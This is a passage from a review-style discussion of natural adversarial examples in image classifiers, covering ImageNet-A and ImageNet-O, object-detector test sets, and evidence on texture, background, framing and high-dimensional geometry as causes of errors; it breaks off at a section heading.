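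The set formula doesn't fit these pictures well. A classifier that must choose from a fixed list mislabels every picture of something not on the list, so $O(x) \neq F(x)$ is true of all of them, and the mistake that matters is the classifier's high confidence.

Accuracy is therefore no use as a measure, so the test uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). It mixes the 2,000 unknown pictures with the 10,000 ImageNet validation images for 200 known classes (50 per class), then ranks them all by the network's confidence, lowest first. The curve plots precision against recall at each point in the ranking. Precision is the share of pictures so far that are unknown, and recall is the share of all unknown pictures that have appeared so far.

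A ranking scores 100% if it puts all the unknown pictures first and about 9% if it puts them all last. A random ranking scores about 2,000/12,000, or 16.67%, so a score of 16% means that the network's confidence is no help in telling unknown things from known ones.

### Baseline scores and transfer to other networks

These are the scores of some common convolutional networks on both sets, in percent:

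| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet 1.1 | 1.12 | 15.31 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.15 | 15.23 |
| VGG-19 | 2.11 | 16.80 |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16 | 16.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17 | 16.20 |
| VGG-16 | 2.63 | 16.58 |
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 16.67 |

DenseNet-121's accuracy is about 90 percentage points lower on ImageNet-A than on normal pictures of the same classes. On ImageNet-O, five of the six networks do slightly worse than chance, which means they tend to be more confident about unknown objects than known ones.

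The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A should score zero on it, because the filter removed every image they classified correctly. The ResNet-50 in the table is therefore presumably a separately trained copy. DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, which have different designs, do no better than this copy, so the failures aren't specific to the ResNet-50 design.

Anyone can make a good network look bad by testing it only on its own mistakes. A network that gets 99% of photographs right will score zero on a set that consists of the other 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that the photographs transfer, meaning that networks with no part in the selection also fail on them. If networks made their mistakes independently, DenseNet-121 would do about as well on ResNet-50's mistakes as on any other photographs of dragonflies or cats, but its accuracy was only 2%. Even a network trained only on artistically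 repainted versions of ImageNet pictures got 2.09%.

Transfer shows that the networks share weaknesses, but the way the photographs were selected still affects the scores. All of these networks learned from the same labelled scenes (the repainted pictures keep the scenes and the labels), so gaps in that training set may explain the shared weaknesses. The size of the drop in accuracy also depends on how strict the filter is. If Hendrycks and colleagues had kept photographs with a few correctly classified crops, every network in the table would probably have scored higher. A test built from ResNet-50's mistakes is also likely to be hardest on networks that resemble ResNet-50, so a different kind of network can gain a few points without being better on photographs in general. Separating these effects would require each network's accuracy on an unfiltered sample of the same downloads, labelled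 just as carefully.

The students who checked the photographs by hand picked dragonflies from a shortlist of supposed dragonflies. Confirming a label is easier than naming an object without a hint, so some of the photographs may be harder for people to identify than the selection suggests.

### The same method for object detectors

*Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied adversarial filtration to object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The paper reports scores for the detector used for selection and for six others, which lets readers examine the effect of selection more closely.

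The detectors were trained on MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes and has 80 object categories. Lau and colleagues ran one of them, EfficientDet-D7, on the training images of OpenImages, which has about 1.9 million pictures and 600 categories. They counted a predicted box as matching a labelled one if the area the boxes shared was more than half the total area they covered together. They then looked for predictions with a confidence above 0.8 that either matched no labelled object or matched one but gave it the wrong name.

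The search found 43,860 pictures with at least one such error. Five people looked at each picture and voted on whether the label or the detector was right. They also checked that the box fitted the object and that the object wasn't blurred, partly hidden or only a drawing or poster. Only 7,934 pictures (18.1%) passed. In the rest, the detector's confident errors were unusable because the label was wrong or the object wasn't clearly visible. Other annotators then drew boxes around all 9,943 objects from the 80 MSCOCO categories in the pictures that passed. The facial-attribute experiments did not check CelebA's labels in this way.

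The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP). It is the area under a precision–recall curve, much as for ImageNet-O, computed for each category and then averaged. The new set, NAO, includes many objects outside the 80 categories, such as a shark that the detector labels as an aeroplane or a coin that it labels as a clock. The last column excludes errors on those objects.

| Detector | MSCOCO | NAO | Relative drop | NAO, known categories only |
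|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 36% | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 60% | 24.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 70% | 17.5 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 72% | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 71% | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 70% | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 (did the selecting) | 53.4 | 13.6 | 75% | 26.6 |

Most of the drop can't come from selection alone, since RetinaNet wasn't used to choose the pictures and its score fell almost as much as EfficientDet-D7's. But selection did have some effect. EfficientDet-D7 scores four points higher than the smaller D4 on MSCOCO but lower on NAO, as one would expect from a test made of D7's mistakes.

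Lau and colleagues conclude that the latest detectors are no more robust on NAO than older ones, citing the similar scores of D7 and Faster R-CNN, but that comparison is unfair to D7. They also report that scores remain considerably worse than on MSCOCO even when unknown objects are excluded. This is true of six detectors, but Faster R-CNN scores slightly higher on NAO without those objects (22.8) than on MSCOCO (21.2). For that detector, the difficulty of NAO seems to come from objects it was not trained to recognize.

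### Generated pictures that only look natural

Some researchers also call an image natural if it merely looks like a photograph. Zhao, Dua and Singh did so in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), two years before ImageNet-A. They used a generative adversarial network, whose generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers, a code, into a picture. A second network $I$ estimates the code for an existing picture $x$. Their attack looks for the closest code $z'$ whose picture gets a different answer from the classifier $f$:

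$$\text{minimise } \|z' - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z')) \neq f(x).$$

This method applies Szegedy's search to a generative model's codes instead of to pixels. A small change to the code can alter the slant or thickness of a handwritten digit, where a pixel attack would add faint speckle. The result looks plausible, but somebody still computed it to fool a network. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly contrast their photographs with samples from generative models.

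Newer methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. At each step, an attacker can use the gradient of the classifier under attack to push the picture towards the wrong class. Collins and colleagues found that this tends to produce almost the same picture as the model would have made without the push, so the method only makes an ordinary crafted example indirectly.

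Their own method, NatADiff, makes two changes. It averages the classifier's scores over several transformed versions of the picture, because invisible perturbations tend to lose their effect when the picture moves or rotates. It also steers the picture towards a mixture of the two classes. If $v_y$ is the direction that makes the picture look more like the true class $y$, and $v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}$ is the direction towards pictures that fit both $y$ and the wrong class $\tilde{y}$, the steering is

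$$(1-\mu)\,\omega\, v_y + \mu\,\rho\, v_{y \cap \tilde{y}}.$$

The number $\mu$, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture, and $\omega$ and $\rho$ set the strength of each part. Collins and colleagues report that the pictures fool other networks much more often than pictures from earlier methods do, and that their overall statistics are closer to those of real misclassified photographs.

There are two reasons not to treat such pictures as evidence about natural errors. First, a method that deliberately adds features of the wrong class makes the true label doubtful, so a person has to confirm that the picture still shows the right class. Haque and colleagues found that images from an earlier diffusion method drifted away from their intended class as the attack went on. Second, the reasoning would be circular. Collins and colleagues built NatADiff on the assumption that networks fail because they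 rely on features that merely accompany a class, so its pictures can't confirm that real photographs fool networks for that reason.

The method of Haque and colleagues produces images that are even further from natural photographs. It first adjusts the numbers that represent a word such as "hamster" in a text-to-image model until the classifier misclassifies the resulting picture. Then it adds an ordinary crafted perturbation, a bounded change to the pixels, to this synthetic picture. The method fools the classifier 79% of the time, but the formula for $A$ at the start of their paper doesn't cover the results, since the pictures don't occur naturally.

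Papers still use "natural" loosely. *VENOM* (2025), another diffusion method, reserves the word for variations that occur in real data and treats such examples as one part of a wider class of unrestricted adversarial examples. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) applies it to generated pictures and even to recoloured photographs. A high success rate in this literature measures how well an attack works, not how often an ordinary photograph fools a network.

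### The change to "adversarially filtered"

Hendrycks and colleagues kept the title "Natural Adversarial Examples" but replaced the term in most of the paper. ImageNet-A contains "7,500 natural adversarial examples" in the original text and "7,500 adversarially filtered images" in the version published in 2021. The old term remains in a few other places, such as a figure caption.

The new wording describes how the researchers chose the photographs without implying why networks fail on them. It no longer suggests that the photographs are closely related to crafted examples. It also makes it clearer that the set depends on the filter, because a different network would have left different photographs.

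The old name is still used, and Collins and colleagues and Haque and colleagues both credit Hendrycks's paper for it. Basart offers "hard-negative examples" as an alternative. A hard negative usually means something outside a class that a network wrongly puts in that class. An alligator that a network labels "lynx" is a hard negative for "lynx", but it is also a hard positive for "alligator", and anyone hoping to correct the error by further training would use it as a hard positive.

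## The view that networks rely on texture, background and framing

Adversarial filtration collects photographs that networks misclassify, but it does not explain the errors. The most common explanation is that networks learn to recognise things that usually accompany an object, such as a surface pattern or a setting, and fail when these are missing or misleading. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), for example, treats natural adversarial examples as a sign that networks may classify images by background or texture.

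### Why training rewards any cue that works

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They demonstrate one with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned to classify by position, which fit the training pictures as well as the intended rule, shape.

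Cows in photographs usually stand on pasture, so a network can also learn to identify them by the grass. The training loss depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class, so it doesn't favor using the animal over the grass if both predict the label equally well.

An invented example shows how a sensible use of such a cue produces bad mistakes. Suppose that a classifier has to separate cows from camels, with equal numbers of each. Grass appears in 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the camel photographs. The outline of the animal is harder to make out, so the classifier detects a cow-like outline in 80% of the cow photographs and 20% of the camel photographs. If the two cues are independent within each class, the lowest loss comes from multiplying the odds that each one gives. For a cow on sand with a clearly detected outline, the odds of cow to camel are

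$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} = \frac{4}{9}.$$

The classifier therefore gives "cow" a probability of 31% and labels the photograph "camel". The presence or absence of grass outweighs the outline in every other combination too, so this classifier gets 90% of ordinary test photographs right and every cow on sand wrong. A classifier that used only the outline would recognise 80% of the cows on sand, but training would not select it because its loss is higher.

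Real networks behave much like this. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise cows at the beach and one that labelled an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep". In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), a trained network recognised cows on grass but did poorly on cows in a home.

If shortcuts cause natural adversarial examples, the misclassified photographs should contain misleading cues. Finding such cues is only weak evidence, because the same photographs may show objects that are small, half hidden or in an odd pose. A stronger test is to change the cue without changing the object and see whether the network's answer changes.

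### The cue-conflict experiments

The best-known evidence about texture comes from pictures whose shape and texture conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 such images in 16 categories. One had the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category, and four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

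When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. (These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common for both people and networks.)

The preference for texture depends on the training pictures. The same researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its share of shape answers was 81%. They also tested a network that can only combine evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the correct class was among its five best guesses 70% of the time, so tiny patches carry a lot of information about the label. When they trained and tested the same design on the repainted pictures,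 the figure was 10%.

These results made "texture bias" a standard explanation for the failures of convolutional networks, but the experiment has serious problems. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the repainting spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that pools evidence from the whole picture. The borrowed textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

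Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into tiles and shuffling them, using a 3-by-3 grid for global shape and a 6-by-6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 pictures. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained.

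| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a network trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

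The paper concludes that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The comparison between columns is not quite fair, because the treatments differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6-by-6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed texture as thoroughly as the shuffling removed shape might hurt the networks' performance far more.

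The shuffling result is still hard to reconcile with a strong version of the texture hypothesis. Each tile in the 6-by-6 grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its texture intact. A network that merely tallied textures should hardly notice the shuffling, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy. (Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges between tiles.)

Neither experiment used natural adversarial examples. Geirhos and colleagues chose source pictures that all four networks classified correctly, and Burgert mostly used pictures that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. The experiments show what networks can be sensitive to, but those sensitivities may not cause the errors on ImageNet-A.

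### Textures in ImageNet-A

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) make the most direct claim about ImageNet-A in *Err on the Side of Texture*. They noticed that photographs ResNet-50 wrongly labelled "honeycomb" had very similar surface patterns, although they showed unrelated objects. To measure how often this happens, they used a collection of 362,880 synthetic texture images in 56 classes, such as "striped", "waffled" and "scaly".

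First they ran all the texture images through a network and counted how many images of texture $i$ it assigned to object class $j$. From the counts they computed a texture association value for every pair:

$$\text{TAV}_{ij} = PT_{ij}\,(1-TH_i)\,PO_{ij}\,(1-OH_j).$$

$PT_{ij}$ is the share of images of texture $i$ that the network assigned to class $j$, and $PO_{ij}$ is the share of images assigned to class $j$ that had texture $i$. The entropy $TH_i$ measures how widely the images of texture $i$ spread over classes, and the entropy $OH_j$ measures how widely the images assigned to class $j$ spread over textures. The value is high when the texture and the class go together almost exclusively. Waffled textures and waffle irons, for example, are strongly associated. The entropies presumably run from 0 to 1, since the terms in brackets could otherwise be negative, but the printed formulas don't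 scale them.

To decide which texture a photograph $x$ contains, they compared the network's output with each texture's row of values:

$$\text{TID}(x) = \arg\max_i \; \frac{p(x)\cdot \text{TAV}_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|\text{TAV}_i\|}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities the network gives to the 1,000 classes. The formula picks the texture whose typical probabilities are most like those for the photograph. A class's dominant texture is the one the formula picks most often for ordinary ImageNet images of that class.

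More than 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture instead matched the dominant one for the class the network wrongly predicted. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains natural adversarial examples and hypothesise that it is a sufficient condition for them.

The design can't support that conclusion, because the photograph enters the formula only through the network's output. If the network assigns a picture a probability of 1 for "honeycomb" and 0 for everything else, the formula for $p(x)$ returns whichever texture has the largest share of its row under "honeycomb". It returns the same texture for every picture with this output, whatever the picture looks like. The texture returned for a confident mistake will therefore tend to match the predicted class and differ from the true class, even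 if texture had nothing to do with the mistake.

The 90% figure is also unsurprising. If the method had assigned the 56 textures at random and equally often, about 98% of the photographs would have received a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. The same circularity affects another of the paper's results, that networks are up to 67% more accurate on ordinary images that contain the dominant texture of their class, because an image is likely to be assigned a different texture simply because the network misclassified it.

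Hoak and colleagues checked the method against human judgement. Ten graduate students each saw 200 ImageNet validation images and picked the best of four textures, one chosen by the formula and three at random. They agreed with the formula 61% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. But networks classify most validation images correctly, and when a network correctly labels a zebra, "striped" is likely to be right. The check would need repeating on ImageNet-A, where the predicted class and the visible object differ.

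The paper's closest evidence that texture bias is sufficient to produce the error is that the network classified more than 25,000 of the texture images, about 7% of the collection, with over 96% confidence. This shows that a texture filling the whole frame can sometimes produce a confident answer. Showing that a texture can override a visible object would take an experiment on real photographs, such as changing the surface of a correctly classified object or smoothing away the suspected texture in a misclassified one.

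Experiments that change how networks are trained have given mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained only on repainted ImageNet pictures did no better on ImageNet-A than an ordinary ResNet-50. This counts against the texture explanation, although training on repainted pictures also lowers accuracy on normal photographs by about 16 points, which could hide a benefit. However, Hoak and colleagues cite a training method that balances shape and texture and did improve accuracy on ImageNet-A.

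Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. Only versions with a strong texture bias did much better on ImageNet-A, the opposite of what the texture explanation predicts. They suggest that the misleading cues may have more to do with shape. But a strong texture bias wasn't enough for a good score, since the most texture-biased version did 10.4% worse than the best one. These results are correlations, and the best versions used modern training recipes that changed many things at once. Still, the results make it unlikely that reducing texture bias alone would remove most of the errors.

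### Removing the background

The evidence about backgrounds is better, because researchers have changed them in the ImageNet-A photographs themselves. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) noticed that objects in ImageNet-A often take up little of the frame, are surrounded by distractions, or appear in unusual places, such as a stingray on a beach. They suspected that large, cluttered and unusual backgrounds caused many of the errors.

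Their first check used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to a network's answer. They applied it to 100 random photographs from ImageNet-A, of which the network got 6% right. In about 70% of the misclassified photographs, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. When the network called a stingray a volcano, for instance, the highlighted area was the ground around the fish. This suggests that the network used the background, but it doesn't show that the answer would have been right without the background.

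Li and colleagues then helped the networks find the object. They trained detectors on 110,664 ImageNet pictures with boxes drawn around objects from the 200 classes, and took the detector's most confident category as the answer. Training EfficientNet-B7, a large and accurate classifier, as a detector would have taken too much compute, so they used another detector to propose 20 regions and the existing classifier to label each one.

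In a separate experiment, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects by hand. They discarded 127 photographs that contained several classes or in which they couldn't find the object even when they knew the label, leaving 7,373 cropped pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent. AdvProp is a training method that adds crafted adversarial examples to the ordinary images.

| Network | Whole photograph | Whole photograph, larger input | With a detector | Cropped by hand |
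|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 10.23 | 25.17 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85 | 7.43 | 22.31 | 34.80 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09 | – | 45.74 | 49.29 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7 | – | 53.95 | 59.63 |

The first two detectors had extra training on box positions, so their gains don't come only from locating the object. The EfficientNet rows are a cleaner test because the classifier did not change. Cropping by hand also left the classifiers unchanged, and it helped every network, including those not used to select the photographs.

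Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the network resizes its input. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by feeding ResNet-50 the crops at close to the object's size in the whole picture. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% for the enlarged crops. Removing the background therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and enlargement for the rest.

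The causes of error depend on the size of the object. Among the 868 photographs in which the longer side of the object was between a sixteenth and an eighth of the network's input width, doubling the input size raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%. The main problem with these photographs seems to be that the object is too small for the network to recognize. Among the 2,140 photographs with the largest objects, doubling the size raised accuracy only from 11.92% to 13.83%, and most of the errors remained even without the background.

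The cropping results show that an object's surroundings cause some of the errors, but they don't establish that the network learned a shortcut, such as using grass to recognize cows. The network may instead be classifying another object in the picture. For one photograph labeled "lynx", the network predicted "park bench", and Grad-CAM highlighted a wooden bridge under the animal. The network could have learned to associate wood with benches, or it could have misclassified the bridge as a bench. Putting the same lynx on different backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations. If learned associations caused the errors, plain but atypical backgrounds should cause them too, even with no other object in view.

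### Zoom and centre bias

Framing matters even when no one has marked where the object is. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, resized each picture to 36 scales and took nine crops at each, in a 3-by-3 grid, for 324 views. They counted a picture as solvable if the network classified at least one view correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A rose from 0.21% to 66.68%, and CLIP's rose from 71.28% to 98.45%. The score of ViT-B/32, a transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches), rose from 9.64% to 78.03%.

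These best-case scores overstate how well zooming works, because 324 attempts at a 200-class problem give a network many chances to be right by luck. Taesiri and colleagues put random guessing at 100%, since 324 guesses are enough to go through every class. Independent random guesses, which can repeat, would include the right class about 80% of the time. A network's answers to overlapping views are far from independent, so it effectively gets fewer than 324 guesses, but the best-case score still doesn't measure how many errors are due to framing.

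A single fixed zoom is a fairer test, because the network gives only one answer per photograph. Enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, and ViT-B/32 reached 24.69%. This method doesn't require anyone to locate the objects, because most of them are near the middle. Taesiri and colleagues compared the nine crop positions and found that the centre beat the worst position by about 25 points on ImageNet-A, but by only one to five points on ImageNet and on two sets of drawings and other renditions.

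This centre bias makes it harder to measure progress with ImageNet-A, because a network can gain many points by relying on the middle of the frame without getting any better at recognising unusual objects. ViT-B/32 already scores 24.69%, about the same as the 24.1% scored by a transformer that other researchers had specially trained for robustness.

Zooming is harder to turn into a general remedy. Taesiri and colleagues adapted a method that briefly retrains the network on altered copies of each test picture to make its answers to them more consistent. They used random zooms as the alterations. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.00% to only 1.31%, and that of the best of three versions rose from 7.97% to 13.61%. Zooming to the centre also failed to help CLIP, which seems to need some background to recognise an object.

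ImageNet-Hard is a test set of 10,980 pictures from several ImageNet-style collections that CLIP got wrong in all 324 views of each picture. EfficientNet-L2, which takes much larger input images, scored 39.0%, the best of the networks that Taesiri and colleagues report. They used a language model to sort that network's errors and classed 39.4% as confusions between related things, such as two species of fish, and 60.6% as confusions between unrelated things. Bad framing probably explains few of these errors. Some are due to bad labels, since Taesiri and colleagues estimate that 14.7% of the labels are wrong or doubtful.

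### Errors that remain after cropping

There is stronger evidence that background and framing cause ImageNet-A errors than that texture does, because changing them changes the networks' predictions. However, they account for only a minority of the errors. Across the six networks that Li and colleagues tested, cropping the photographs by hand reduced the number of errors by between 18% and 31%. ResNet-50 still misclassified 74.8% of the cropped photographs, and EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp misclassified 40.4%.

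Texture may well account for some of the remaining errors, since a crop keeps the object's surface and anything in front of it. A network labelled a monarch butterfly "apron", and Li and colleagues suspect that the gauze covering it was the cause. They attribute other errors to unusual shapes, as when a network took a red fox for a flamingo. They based these judgements on looking at the pictures, and nobody has measured how many of the remaining errors each cause produces.

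Li and colleagues built ImageNet-A-Plus to study these errors separately. They dropped photographs in which the object was extremely small for its class and those that ResNet-50 recognised once cropped. They cropped the remaining 3,286 so that the object filled about as much of the frame as it does in normal ImageNet pictures. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp classified 49.57% of these correctly, up from 35.48% of the uncropped originals.

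They also tested people on 600 of these pictures. Four volunteers studied three examples of each of the 200 classes, and the two who then scored at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures took the test. They got 79.5% and 76.7% right. The gap of nearly 30 points between them and the best network is probably real, but part of it comes from the selection, which removed pictures that were easy for ResNet-50 but did not similarly filter out pictures that were easy for people.

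Many of these pictures are difficult for people too. Each of the two people tested missed more than a fifth of the 600 pictures, and both missed the same 47 (8%), even after some practice on the classes. The networks were most accurate on the pictures that both people recognised and least accurate on those that neither did.

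## The view that the errors follow from high-dimensional geometry and brittle features

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces may explain why a change too small to see can flip a network's answer, which neither background nor texture obviously explains. Image classifiers take inputs with thousands of dimensions and get some of them wrong. In a space that large, almost every image can lie close to a misclassified one, even if only a tiny share of images are misclassified. An attacker can then produce an error by slightly changing nearly any photograph, and a camera will occasionally record one by chance. On this view, natural and crafted adversarial examples belong to the same set of errors and differ only in how people found them.

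### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (earlier titled *Adversarial Spheres*), studied this idea on an artificial problem where the right answer is always known. Every input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Points in one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points in the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A perfect classifier only has to measure a point's distance from the centre.

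A small network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search using projected gradient descent, started from random points on the inner sphere, still found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. After every step, the search moved the point back onto its own sphere so that its correct class never changed. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

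This is a small version of the puzzle that Szegedy and colleagues raised, in which a network has a near-perfect test score but almost every input has a misclassified neighbour. It arises because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, a polar cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98 above the plane of the equator. In 500 dimensions, such a cap starts at a height of about 0.10, close to the equator and so to most of the points.

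A cap is also the arrangement that keeps a given amount of error as far as possible from everything else. Gilmer and colleagues used this to prove a limit that holds for any classifier. If $p$ is the share of the inner sphere that it classifies correctly (at least half), the average distance from a point to the nearest error is

$$d(E) \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

$E$ is the set of misclassified points and $n$ is the number of dimensions. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution falls. The $O$ omits a constant, which is 1 in the paper's plots. An accuracy of 99% gives $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 2.33$, so the limit on the distance in 500 dimensions is about 0.10. An accuracy of 99.9999% makes errors ten thousand times rarer but only doubles the limit, to about 0.21.

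The researchers also trained 60 networks of three designs, and the measured distances to their errors were all close to the maximum that their error rates allowed. Reshaping the decision boundary could not have moved the errors much further away without also reducing the error rate.

High dimension doesn't make errors inevitable, though. One of the three designs has a decision boundary simple enough to inspect, an ellipsoid with the equation $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, where $z$ is the input after a rotation. It separates the spheres perfectly if all 500 values of $\alpha_i$ are between 0.59 and 1. Every value was in that range when the network trained on unlimited fresh points. With only a million training points, 325 of the 500 were outside it, but the network made no errors on 20 million test points. A typical point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so the wrong values average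 out. An attacker looks for an unusual point, with much of its length in the directions where $\alpha_i$ is wrong.

The same geometry implies that a typical error is very close to a correctly classified point, since errors are a small minority with such points all around them. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, the same approximation implies that at most about one error in 4,000 is more than 0.1 away from the nearest correctly classified point. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples have no special characteristic that distinguishes them from other errors. This closeness is the best theoretical reason to expect natural adversarial examples in Rozsa's narrower sense, and it fits the finding that a tiny change corrected nearly 73% of the errors on faces.

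However, real images don't fill a sphere evenly, and the limit may be much looser for them. For MNIST, the paper describes a hypothetical set of errors that contains 1% of the digits but is an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Its errors were about five times closer than its error rate required, so on MNIST the error rate alone can't explain why crafted examples are so close.

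### From errors in noise to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied similar reasoning to real photographs. They took a clean image, added Gaussian noise to it many times, and counted how often the network misclassified the result. Suppose that the decision boundary near the image is flat, and that noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per value causes a share $\mu$ of errors. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

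$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For example, suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, about 25 grey levels, causes 1% errors. $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326, so the boundary lies $0.1 \times 2.326$, or about 0.233, from the image. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is $0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 38.8. A typical noisy copy is therefore about 167 times as far from the image as the nearest error. A change of length 0.233 spread equally over all the values would move each one by about 0.15 of a grey level.

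The nearest error is much closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, because noise moves the image only about 0.1 in any single direction, including the direction of the boundary. Nearly all of the noise's length lies in the other 150,527 directions, which don't affect the classification. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a length of about 0.17, and the nearest error would be further away than a typical noisy copy.

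The flat boundary is a strong assumption, because the misclassified images near the photograph must fill one side of a single surface that stays flat out to the distances that noise reaches. If a network instead classified everything within a distance of 39 from the photograph correctly and everything beyond that wrongly, about 1% of the noisy copies would still be misclassified, but the nearest error would be 39 away instead of 0.233. The calculation also assumes that people would give the noisy copies the same label as the original.

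One version of the result holds for an error region of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a *noisy copy* to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. In the example with the curved boundary, the clean photograph is far from any error, but a typical noisy copy is very close to one.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes 1% errors and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images were close to the flat-boundary prediction, though it can be well off for a single photograph. For a picture of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246. The search found an error of the expected class at 0.189 and one of a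 different class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clearer exception, because it had become more robust to small perturbations without making fewer errors in noise.

The formula also gives a rough distance from the boundary for Pedraza's webcam footage of a pen, which Xception labelled "revolver" in 60% of the frames. If the camera's noise was roughly Gaussian and the boundary roughly flat, the noise-free picture lay past the boundary by only a quarter of the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. As this view holds, such a photograph is a natural adversarial example because it happened to fall just across a boundary that runs close to many photographs.

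Ford and colleagues found another accidental case. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images correctly classified 57% of very noisy test images, but only 10% of the published copies of those images, which are compressed as JPEG files. The two versions are hard for a person to tell apart, and nobody designed the compression to fool a network.

Some corruptions behave differently from noise. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, but it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on pictures with severely reduced contrast. An unusual photograph can differ from the training images in ways that have little to do with how close the nearest decision boundary is.

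### Brittle features that help with classification

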